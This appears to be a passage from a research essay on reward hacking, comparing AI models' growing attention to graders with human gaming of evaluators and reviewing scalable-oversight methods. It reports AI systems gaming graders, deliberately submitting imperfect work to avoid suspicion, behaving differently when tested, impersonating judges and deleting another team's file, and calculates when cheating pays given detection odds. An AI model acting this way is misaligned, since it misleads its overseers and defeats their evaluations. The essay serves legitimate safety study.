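Turner's alternative explanation for reward hacking is that the model has only learned an unintended way to finish the task. In gpt-oss-120b, at least, the model had learned more than that. The planted documents never mentioned editing tests, and a habit of editing tests wouldn't make a model write comprehensions because the grader likes them. But the comparison covers only the models before and after this training, so it doesn't show how quickly they came to track the grader.

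### When a model doubts the documents

These measurements depend on the models believing what they read. The researchers searched the models' reasoning for doubts about the planted beliefs and found no clear cases, but they aren't sure the method will work on more capable models. In the online discussion *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, one reader asked whether the method works only because developers don't yet use such tests in training, so models haven't learned to be suspicious.

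A suspicious model could ignore the planted preference, or do whatever it thought the testers wanted. A small gap could therefore mean that the model isn't seeking reward, doesn't believe the documents or doesn't remember them. If models became more suspicious as they became more capable, the gap could shrink even while reward-seeking increased.

### Models that reason about their graders

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied the same stage of o3's training by reading the model's written reasoning. They counted how often it considered feedback or oversight that wasn't part of the scenario, which they call metagaming. In one test, the model considered whether "hidden tests" would catch the way it had got around a requirement.

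Metagaming became more common during training, in both alignment and capability tests. In alignment tests, the share of answers that included a remark that the model's alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the developers hadn't trained the model on such tests. In the test about falsifying reports, metagaming increased steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend.

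Over the same period, the model didn't become significantly better at telling tests from real use when asked afterwards. As in the experiments with planted documents, the model's inclination seems to have changed more than its ability. The inclination also depended on the stakes. As training went on, the model reasoned more and more about being evaluated when a prompt warned that a high score would stop developers from deploying it, but not when a prompt warned that a low score would.

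The model didn't necessarily behave worse as it reasoned more about oversight. In a test where it could give a safety board false answers, its rate of misbehaviour ended close to where it started. Successful reward hacking in training also remained very rare. So a model can pay more attention to its graders for a long time without any obvious change in its behaviour.

Counting these thoughts requires judgement. The model increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for its overseers, and it took extensive manual review to notice this. A critic in *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* objects to the category itself, arguing that a prompt has no "narrative" apart from what its author had in mind. A reply defends the category with the example of a model that decides not to cheat because a monitor might be watching, when nobody has mentioned a monitor.

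Models also sometimes aim at the grader without mentioning it in their written reasoning. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two o3 checkpoints mentioned graders in 30–32% of transcripts but aimed their final action at the grader in 39–42%. Both rates were similar at the two checkpoints, so not every measure increased as much as the gap in the promise test.

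#### What safety training removed

Later training, including safety training, had mixed effects on metagaming. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the late checkpoint with the o3 that OpenAI released:

| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misbehaviour, late checkpoint | Misbehaviour, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying reports | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
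| Underperforming to avoid consequences | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

In a third test, which used an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. The improvement in the first row could mean that the model had learned to be honest for its own sake or that it had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight, and the researchers can't yet tell which. Metagaming was rare in ordinary use, appearing in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT conversations.

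#### Reports on Anthropic's models

Højmark and colleagues summarize three similar findings from 2026 in Anthropic's system cards, which report how the company tested each model. Early in its training, Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and adapted its answers to match. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, Anthropic also found signs in the model's internal activity that it was aware of a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one. The card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a model that obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

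The card for Claude Fable 5 has the best evidence that awareness of the grader affects behaviour. The model internally represented training tasks that were easy to hack differently from other tasks, and this difference grew during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward. The model had therefore been using that representation to get higher scores. The finding as summarized doesn't show whether the model began doing this gradually or suddenly.

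Models are also getting better at recognizing tests. According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 leaps forward*, the UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.8 could tell real deployment data from synthetic copies 79% of the time, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7. A model that can tell them apart could behave well only when it thinks someone is checking.

### Cheating rates across current models

If capability alone determined when a model starts to game its grader, the most capable models should cheat at least as much as weaker ones. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a comparison of how often 20 models cheat when acting as agents, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its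 purpose and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

The table combines figures from the tracker with others from Faisal and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the same results:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
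|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost 80 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, even though Astra is the more capable model. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, Astra's previous version led on most evaluations in a comparison that included Gemini 3.8 Flash. These results are strong evidence against the idea that models inevitably start cheating openly once they are capable enough.

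These results are weaker evidence against a threshold in reward-seeking. A model that seeks reward and believes that honest work earns it would also have a low cheating rate, as o3's late checkpoint did when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. The strongest models may also be best at recognizing a test. And some of the scenarios, such as the one with the deleted file, test for carelessness as much as for pleasing a grader.

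Differences in training probably explain much of the spread. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured cheating, which it defines as breaking a rule or going outside the task's scope, in its own cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, each over 475 runs. The margin of error is about three points, so the three successive OpenAI models showed no clear trend. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI concluded that training techniques, "not just raw capability", substantially shape cheating.

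A model's cheating rate also depends heavily on the test. GPT-5.6 Sol was unremarkable in AISI's comparison, but the evaluation group METR detected more cheating in it than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In Vaid's experiments, agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the AI monitor that reads the transcripts may miss some cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on such a monitor by building known exploits into the tasks, so that a program can register when a model uses one.

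Low cheating rates may also take more and more work to maintain. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* says that reducing reward hacking in training "becomes harder as models advance", and that the company's pre-release checks had missed severe misbehaviour. The pressure to cheat could therefore keep growing while developers keep the measured rate flat by removing exploitable tasks and adding alignment training. If those efforts fell slightly behind, cheating could rise quickly even though the pressure had grown gradually.

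## How people in organizations learn to game their evaluators

The o3 experiments follow one model through one training run. Organizations offer a longer record because employers and governments have judged people by imperfect measures for decades. In the most informative cases, researchers could tell real improvement from gaming because they had a second measurement that nobody had a reason to influence.

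### Why effort follows the measure

Incentive pay is rarer than simple economic theory predicts. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains this with a model in which an employee divides effort between several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to test scores. The tests covered basic skills, so critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

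In the simplest version, two tasks are equally tiring per hour, and the employee will willingly do a certain amount of work without a bonus. On a fixed salary, the employee doesn't care how that time is divided and follows the employer's wishes. Once the measured task earns a bonus, however small, the employee loses money by spending time on the other task, and so drops it. If the unmeasured task is essential, the employer does best to pay no bonus.

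This abrupt switch depends on the two tasks being perfect substitutes. The general model also allows tasks that compete only partly. As an illustration, suppose that effort *t*<sub>1</sub> on the measured task and *t*<sub>2</sub> on the unmeasured one cost the employee

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}t_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}t_2^2 + k\,t_1 t_2 - b\,(t_1 + t_2)$$

Here *b* is the satisfaction of doing some work, and *k* is how much work on one task makes the other more tiring. If each unit of measured effort earns a bonus α, the employee's best choice for the unmeasured task is

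$$t_2 = \frac{b}{1+k} - \frac{k\,\alpha}{1-k^2}$$

With *b* at 10, the results are as follows:

| How strongly the tasks compete (*k*) | Unmeasured effort without a bonus | Bonus at which it reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.99 | 5.0 | 0.1 |

The more easily an employee can move effort between tasks, the more suddenly they neglect the tasks that aren't measured. But this employee knows from the beginning what the employer measures, so the neglect isn't caused by a better understanding of the evaluator.

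*Learning to Game the System* (Li, Mukherjee and Vasconcelos, 2020) models how a worker learns to game a performance measure. The worker has two tasks and doesn't know which one the current measure depends on more. Neglecting a task is risky, but if nobody notices, the worker has privately learned which task is safe to neglect. The paper cites General Electric, where reviews by colleagues helped to identify good managers for the first few years, until employees learned to arrange good ratings for everyone.

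### Gaming that developed over years

The best-documented case of this kind is an American job-training programme for poor people, which more than 620 local centres ran after 1982. The Department of Labor rewarded the centres mainly for the share of trainees who had a job on the day the centre closed their case. The centres had some freedom to choose that day, and *Making Government Accountable* (Courty and Marschke, 2003) describes how they used it.

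Under an earlier programme, some centres had kept trainees enrolled for two or three years after last contact, apparently to avoid reporting failures. The Department therefore required centres to close a case within 90 days of the last service. Managers then immediately closed the cases of trainees who had jobs, and closed the others as soon as they found work or the 90 days ran out. Without this timing, the reported employment rate would have been about 20% lower.

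Two findings suggest that centres delayed closing unsuccessful cases to protect their awards rather than to give trainees more help. Near the end of the financial year, centres far above or far below their target tended to close these cases sooner, while centres just above the target held them back until the next year, when they would no longer threaten the current year's award. The centres that timed their reports most also produced the smallest gains in trainees' earnings, which suggests that tracking the best date used up staff time. Courty and Marschke likewise conclude in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* that the practice was more than an accounting trick and harmed the programme's real goal.

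In 1990 the Department began to measure employment over the three months after a case closed. Of the 11 centre administrators who answered a question about this, nine said their staff now monitored former trainees throughout that period. One centre phoned them in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13. Some centres offered childcare or transport, and some pressed employers to keep trainees on until the third month. All the administrators said contact ended after the third month. Some of this help may have been useful, but part of the effort had moved to the new measurement date. In 2000 a new law extended the period to six months and added a measure of the change in trainees' earnings.

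Courty and Marschke describe a loop in which managers learn to game a measure, officials notice and change it, and managers learn to game the new one, so gaming changed form with each new rule. Nobody plotted how gaming grew between rules, so we don't know whether managers needed weeks or years to work out the best timing. Longer measurement periods limited gaming, because a centre can't easily keep someone in a job for six months by choosing a date.

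The loop also means that officials can't judge a measure by how well it tracked the goal before they started using it. Once employment rates determine budgets, centres with high rates might go from producing the largest earnings gains to producing the smallest. This is another example of Goodhart's law. In *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures*, Courty and Marschke (2008) propose testing for it by comparing how closely a measure follows the true goal before and after an organization introduces it.

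#### Hospital targets and school tests

In the 2000s, the government set targets for English public hospitals and combined them with what Bevan and Hood (2006) call "an element of terror" in *What's Measured Is What Matters*. They argue that governing this way means assuming that part of performance can stand for the whole and that gaming doesn't matter. Their related article *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* counts waiting times among the few things that can be measured well, whereas much of clinical quality had no usable data. In this situation, the multitask model predicts that hospitals will neglect the work that isn't measured.

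According to Li, Mukherjee and Vasconcelos, English hospitals learned over time to meet targets through "creative compliance", including new procedures that seriously harmed care. This account fits learning through experience, but it doesn't measure how fast gaming grew. Little prevented gaming without data on quality. When a hospital met its targets, neither the government nor the public could tell whether all was well or gaming had produced the figures.

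School tests offer a better check, because American pupils also take the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which has no consequences for their teachers. In an interview with Education Week (2008), the researcher Daniel Koretz called Kentucky's gains on its state test "bogus" because NAEP scores didn't show matching gains. In Texas during the 1990s, minority pupils' scores rose much more on the state test than on NAEP. *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* found considerable score inflation of this kind in several states with quite different testing systems.

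Teachers can inflate test scores without breaking any rule by concentrating on the topics and question formats that keep coming up. Koretz's theory predicts that scores will rise faster than real learning, particularly in the early years of a new test. That would mean teachers learn the evaluator's habits gradually, with no threshold. Comparing the scores with results on a second test can expose the inflation but doesn't stop it, and Koretz said that officials had often turned down researchers who wanted to make such comparisons.

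### Jumps when the stakes or the obstacles changed

Some teachers went further and altered their pupils' answers. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) searched Chicago's records for 1993 to 2000 for classes where scores rose sharply and then failed to rise the following year, and where the answer sheets contained improbable patterns, such as a block of identical answers to hard questions. These two features are nearly unrelated in honest classes, so an excess of classes with both indicates cheating.

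Jacob and Levitt estimate that serious cheating affected at least 4–5% of classes each year. Their detection method misses many cases. When they altered three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, it detected the change only 4% of the time. But the classes it flagged had usually cheated. In 2002 the city retested selected classes under supervision. Classes suspected of cheating had gained 28.8 points in reading over the year on the original test but only 12.6 on the retest. Classes with large gains but ordinary answer patterns had gained 20.6 points on the original test and 21.1 on the retest.

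In 1996 Chicago began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of pupils reached the national standard in reading, and soon afterwards it stopped promoting pupils in certain grades who failed the tests. Cheating by teachers rose sharply in low-achieving classes but not in average or better ones. For a class well below average, each policy raised the probability of cheating on a given test by around half a percentage point, from a typical rate of 1.1%. Teachers had always been able to cheat, and the policies gave them more to gain from it without giving them any new insight into the test.

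Cheating was also more likely in a class if other classes in the school cheated, or if the same classroom had cheated the year before. Teachers may have copied each other, but a head teacher or test coordinator may also have altered the answer sheets centrally. *Bad Apples or Bad Orchards?* supports the second explanation, since it found that large cheating scandals tended to arise when school and district leaders coordinated the cheating.

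Practical obstacles and norms both seem to have kept teachers from cheating more. Cheating was less common in classes that combined two grades, where a teacher would have had to falsify two different tests, and more common where teachers supervised their own pupils. Jacob and Levitt also noticed many classes in which almost everyone had filled in the last questions with the same letter. Guessing carried no penalty, so teachers could defend this as a test-taking strategy, but most teachers apparently did not go as far as forging answers.

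Volkswagen's engineers used a more elaborate method, and they didn't need years of experience to find it. According to the US Department of Justice, they began designing a diesel engine for the American market in about 2006 and realized that it couldn't meet the stricter emissions standards there. They then wrote software that recognized the standard laboratory test, in which a car runs on rollers, and limited emissions during the test but allowed more on the road. The Truth About Cars' *Indictment* (2016) describes a 2014 update, presented as a warranty repair, that apparently made the cheating work better.

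Volkswagen sold nearly 600,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that detected emissions tests and fully turned on the pollution controls only during them. Regulators missed it until researchers at West Virginia University compared the cars' emissions in tests with their emissions on the road. The failure looked sudden to the public, although it had gone on for years.

This is the closest human parallel to a model that behaves well only when someone is checking. The engineers could cheat because they knew the test, and they switched to cheating abruptly. But they seem to have switched because they couldn't build a compliant engine. Bottman and Oblomkov's models similarly stopped making honest attempts when these earned too little reward.

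### When the auditor depends on the plant

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the researchers found that 59% did.

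In a two-year experiment, researchers changed who chose and paid some plants' pollution auditors, and gave those auditors incentives to report accurately. The auditors' reports became more truthful, and the plants they inspected polluted less. Gaming was normal before the experiment, and it declined when the auditors' incentives changed, with no sign that the plants understood their auditors any less well. The researchers made several changes at once, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered most.

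### From employees to models

In all six cases, people moved towards whatever satisfied the evaluator, which supports the direction claim. The cases offer much less support for the sharpness claim, because the abrupt changes followed new rules, higher stakes or an engine that couldn't pass its test. No study measured how well people could predict their evaluators and then checked whether gaming jumped. Researchers also choose cases where something went wrong, so these examples don't show how often measures fail.

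Employees have different scruples, so cheating rises more gradually with pressure in a workforce than it would among copies of one model. Suppose that 1,000 teachers each begin to cheat when pressure passes a personal limit, and that these limits are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Raising the pressure from 40 to 50 adds 100 cheats. If 1,000 copies of one model all have a limit of 45, the same increase makes all of them start cheating. A real model's limit would vary from task to task, which would make the change less abrupt, but its copies wouldn't differ in character as teachers do.

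Copies of a model also share what they learn in training, because an update to the model's weights reaches every copy that uses them, whereas a manager who discovers the best date to close a case has to tell colleagues. Vaid's experiments showed that AI agents can spread a cheat even without such an update. Models also get feedback much faster. A Chicago class took four tests a year, so a teacher would see about 100 class results in 25 years. A single training step in Lyu and colleagues' experiments used 256 scored outputs. A change that is gradual over thousands of scores could therefore be complete before developers next check the model.

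Severe penalties make cheating rarer, but the cheating that remains is more likely to be well hidden, as Volkswagen's was. If an employee would gain 1 point from a successful cheat and lose 50 from being dismissed, cheating is worthwhile only when the chance of success exceeds 50/51, or about 98%. The bank's model needs a chance of only about 86%, because it loses much less when it fails. A model should therefore begin gaming earlier, while its predictions are still fairly poor and reviewers catch many attempts. This makes a milder switch, with more warning, more likely.

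Professional norms can stop people from using exploits they know about. Developers can try to train similar norms into a model, but the characters that Khursheed and colleagues trained didn't stop their model from learning to cheat. If norms are weaker in models, an exploit that earns reward can become more common than answer-forging did in Chicago.

Limited time, however, makes people more likely than models to neglect unmeasured work. Holmstrom and Milgrom's employee neglects it because effort is tiring. A model doesn't get tired, so a lack of reward alone shouldn't make it drop a good habit. The bank's model leaves out locks only because they lower its score. Good work that doesn't lower the score may survive training even if nobody checks it. Length limits and penalties for slow answers weaken this protection by forcing a tradeoff between measured and unmeasured quality.

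People also plan ahead. Li, Mukherjee and Vasconcelos show that an employer can discourage corner-cutting by replacing measures at random. Suppose a worker has to risk 5 points to find a step they can safely skip, and skipping it then gains them 0.65 points per program. They need eight programs to make up the 5 points. If the employer has a 10% chance of changing the measure after each program, the discovery stays useful for nine more programs on average, so the risk is worth taking. With a 20% chance, it stays useful for only four, so a sensible worker wouldn't try.

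Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't involve this calculation, because it reinforces whatever scores well now, even if the grader is about to change. Randomly replacing graders could still weaken a habit that the next grader penalizes, but it wouldn't keep the model from developing it.

A model that doesn't reason about its grader is also slower to find an exploit, because it has to find one by trial and error, while Volkswagen's engineers could design a complete exploit from their knowledge of the test. Reasoning about the grader removes this disadvantage, and the model still has the copies and rapid feedback that the engineers lacked.

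## Whether better raters can keep ahead of the model

A model's predictions about its raters can go out of date. In the banking example, a program without a lock scores higher on average because reviewers catch only 5% of timing flaws. If the bank gives them a tool that raises this to 15%, a program without a lock averages 7.95 points and one with a lock scores 8. Writing the lock is then the better choice again, although the reviewers still miss most of these flaws and the model hasn't changed. Whether gaming raises the score depends on the model's ability relative to its raters', and developers can help raters catch more flaws.

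### The incremental reply

This suggests an answer to the threshold argument. Each generation of models learns to exploit some of its raters' errors. Developers find the exploits, retrain the raters or give them help, and train the next generation on the improved judgements. No exploit earns high ratings for long, so satisfying the raters never becomes a better general strategy than doing the task.

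The reply depends on three conditions:

1. Failure is gradual, so developers see minor cases before serious ones.
2. Developers find errors faster than models learn to exploit new ones.
3. Correction teaches models to be honest, not to hide their exploits better.

The reply works only if failure is gradual, and according to premise 5 it won't be. Using the reply against premise 5 therefore assumes the point in dispute. The reply can show only why gradual failure would be manageable.

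Suppose models learn five new exploits a month, and developers fix half of those in use at the end of each month. The number left after each round of fixes settles at five. If developers fix only a fifth each month, it settles at 20. Researchers working on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, try to raise the share that developers can fix.

### Critics that point out flaws

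The simplest way to help raters is to give them another AI model. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people worked on difficult tasks while chatting with an unreliable language model. They did substantially better than the model did alone, and better than they did without it.

OpenAI then trained models to criticize code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, report that these critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless", mostly in tasks that didn't involve code. But a critic can invent bugs and mislead the person it is supposed to help. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer.

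*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigates when a critic helps a weaker AI judge. A strong model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and the judge decided whether it was correct. In three of five pairings of strong and weak models, the critic clearly improved the judge's verdicts. The judges endorsed 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as without the critic. Endorsing fewer wrong answers is useful because verifiers that overrate answers did the most damage in Arunkumar and colleagues' experiments.

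In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the solution much less often after receiving a critique. To help, a critic therefore has to know more than the judge, and the judge has to check its objections, though five pairings are too few to establish this as a rule. Elasky and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that larger models write answers that are harder to criticize but are also better critics, so greater ability helps both the model writing the answer and the critic.

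### Debate

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Each debater is meant to expose flaws in the other's case that the judge would have missed.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) reported five experiments with 507 people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. People chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one assigned statement, which could be the false one.

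Guessing would be right half the time, so these judges did not do well even after the debate. A weighted vote among several judges did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance. The debaters had not been trained against their judges, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen once they had learned what persuades people.

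In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did train the debaters, using an AI judge. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash solved competition-style mathematics problems, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored the solutions. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the model's score rose while its accuracy fell, and the judge got steadily worse at recognizing correct answers. The model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its answers contained them less than a third of the way through training.

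In the debate version, the same network also learned to play the critic. When the judge gave the solver a reward of *r*, the critic received 1 − *r*. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy stayed close to its peak of 74.7%. The peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with a grader that checked the final answers. Debate training used a learning rate four times lower and spent half of each batch on the critic, so slower learning may partly explain why the judge stayed reliable for longer.

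When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, the model exploited it faster. Letting the solver reply to the critique brought accuracy with the weaker judge almost back to the level the stronger judge reached with a critique alone. Extra help can therefore make up for a weaker rater, at least over this range of rater strength.

But the critic can game the judge too. In early runs without a length limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. A limit of 150 words or fewer prevented this. Against the weakened judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. When they also tried rewarding a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly, even though the same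 model could learn to recognize correct solutions accurately.

### Training models to be easy to check

Developers can also train the model to write work that a weak rater can check, instead of strengthening the rater. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* that rewarding a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems made its solutions harder for people to evaluate in limited time.

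They therefore trained it against a smaller model, the checker, which learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The larger model earned reward for convincing the checker, with correct solutions in its helpful role and incorrect ones in its sneaky role. The two models took turns training, so the checker kept learning from the larger model's latest misleading solutions.

The checker became harder to fool over successive rounds. People also became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, even though the model had trained against a small network, not people. This supports the idea that weak AI checkers can stand in for people. However, people became less accurate at judging the sneaky solutions, so training that makes honest work clearer can also produce more convincing mistakes if a model ever adopts the sneaky role.

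The final model's solutions were easier to check, but it solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correct answers. The method also requires known answers, which developers lack for the tasks where they most need help.

### Correcting for what the rater believed

Raters will still make some mistakes however much help they get. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes correcting for them afterwards. When raters approved of the robot hand that only seemed to grasp a ball, ordinary training rewarded hovering. If developers had known that the raters believed the hand was holding the ball, they could have credited the approval to grasping instead.

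In their model, people value features of what happened, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. Let *R*<sub>ω</sub> be the value that a rater places on feature ω, λ<sub>ω</sub> the extent to which the feature is really present, and ε<sub>ω</sub> the extent to which the rater believes it is. The true value and the rater's score are then

$$G = \sum_{\omega} \lambda_{\omega} R_{\omega}, \qquad G_{\text{obs}} = \sum_{\omega} \epsilon_{\omega} R_{\omega}$$

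Developers who know the rater's beliefs can work out *R* from the scores, then use it to calculate *G*. They need less detail about those beliefs than in the earlier theorem on partly informed raters, where a belief is a probability for every possible course of events.

The bank's scores illustrate the calculation. Suppose a program's value is a basic amount, plus something for security and something for readability. Reviewers give 8 to a secure program with a lock, which is harder to read. They give 9 to a readable program when they overlook its missing lock and believe it is secure, and 2 when they notice the lock is missing. These scores fit a basic amount of 1, plus 7 for security and 1 for readability. The readable program without a lock is therefore worth 2 whether or not reviewers notice the flaw, and training can use 2 instead of 9.

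The method fails if reviewers never notice a missing lock. We can tell from the scores of 8 and 9 that readability is worth 1 point, but not what security is worth, because the scores would be the same if security were worth nothing and the basic amount were 8. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs, taken together, cover the combinations of features that can occur. For the bank, this means reviewers must recognize some insecure programs as insecure.

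Developers also need to know what the rater believed and what really happened. Lang and Forré suggest approximating the rater's beliefs with the internal representations of large AI models, but they haven't tested this. A model's knowledge of its raters' mistakes is a danger under Premise 2, but here developers could use it to correct the training signal, though only if they could extract it reliably. Christiano and colleagues describe that problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*.

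### How oversight changes as the gap grows

How long raters can keep up depends on how much each side gains from greater ability. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this by having AI models play games in which an attacker tries to get past an overseer. They gave every model a separate Elo rating, the measure used in chess, for each role. If the overseer's rating is *E*<sub>G</sub> and the attacker's is *E*<sub>H</sub>, the overseer wins with probability

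$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

Suppose the overseer starts 200 points ahead and gains 100 points per generation, while the attacker gains 150. The overseer's chance of winning falls from 76% to 50% after four generations and to 24% after eight. If both gained 100 points per generation, it would stay at 76%. The incremental reply therefore doesn't require raters to be as capable as models, as long as raters get better at catching mistakes as fast as models get better at hiding them.

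Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with the models' general ability, for which they used ratings from Chatbot Arena. From the fitted lines, they estimated how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points above the original overseer:

| Game | The overseer's task | Who gains more from general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the secret killer in a group | Overseer | 13.5% |
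| Debate | Pick the side with the correct answer | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | Attacker | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | Overseer | 9.4% |

Debate seems to perform best, but a judge who guessed would succeed half the time. These estimates already include the benefit of nested oversight, in which a trusted model helps to align a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so three steps with a 90% chance each would all succeed only 73% of the time.

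The backdoor game most resembles the bank's problem. More capable attackers won more often, but only because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of weaker attackers. So in this game, greater general ability did not make the models better at deceiving their reviewers.

The researchers told the models to act as attackers and didn't train them to deceive, and the games are much simpler than real oversight. The smooth decline also comes partly from the method, because the Elo formula can't produce a sudden drop. The method does allow for a minimum level of general ability below which a model can't play a game competently, and the researchers saw this pattern in a simple counting game. If gaming raters worked the same way, it would begin at a recognizable level of ability and then increase steadily.

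### Errors that nobody notices

Wentworth objects to the incremental reply because he thinks repeated correction works worst on the errors that matter here. In the discussion of Davis's dialogues, he argued that when a cycle of testing and repair fails, it is usually because nobody notices the problem. A model might recommend products that involve slightly more slave labour, a difference that even experts would struggle to trace. Or it might recommend something like leaded petrol, which worked well at first but did terrible damage over decades. Raters score such answers within minutes, so the model learns to ignore these consequences.

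Unnoticed errors also build up while developers fix others. In the earlier example, models learn five exploits a month. If developers never detect one in ten of these and fix half of the detectable ones each month, about four or five detectable exploits remain in use. The undetectable ones grow by one every two months, so there are 12 after two years. The developers' records would include only the detectable ones, so the problem would look stable and manageable.

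Wentworth would not accept rising human approval as evidence that correction is working. He made the same objection to Stiennon and colleagues' overoptimization curve, in which human ratings were the standard. He preferred experiments such as Burns and colleagues' study of weak supervisors, where researchers have a better standard than the training labels.

OpenAI's critic models partly address the problem of unnoticed errors, since they found some in data that had been rated "flawless". Critics help when people can recognize a flaw once it's pointed out, as they could with a missing lock. They help much less with consequences that neither the critic nor the rater can foresee. Some unnoticed errors might also never arise if, as Simplicia hopes, good behaviour carries over to situations that people can't check.

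Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that the past success of the incremental approach may be a poor guide because it came under favourable conditions. Developers can correct problems when a person can read a record of what a model did and judge whether it was acceptable. He thought people could still do this with the models of November 2025, whose work was sometimes too long to read easily but not beyond human understanding. He expects checking behaviour to get harder as models improve, but sees no equally basic reason why examining their internal workings must also get harder.

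### Honesty or patience

Developers who catch a model deceiving them can penalize it, but Cotra argued in her 2022 scenario that penalizing such warning signs would probably select for patience. Alex, the model in the scenario, could avoid the penalties by learning never to deceive people or by learning to wait until it was unlikely to be caught.

A calculation shows how this could mislead developers. Suppose a model's opportunities to cheat have chances of success spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and the model can predict each one exactly. If cheating successfully gains 1 point and getting caught loses 6, cheating raises the model's expected score on the 14% of opportunities with the best chances. The model cheats successfully on about 13% of all opportunities and gets caught on 1%. If developers raise the penalty to 50 points, it cheats successfully on about 2% and gets caught on 0.02%. The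 cases that developers see have fallen by a factor of about 50, but successful cheating has fallen only by a factor of seven.

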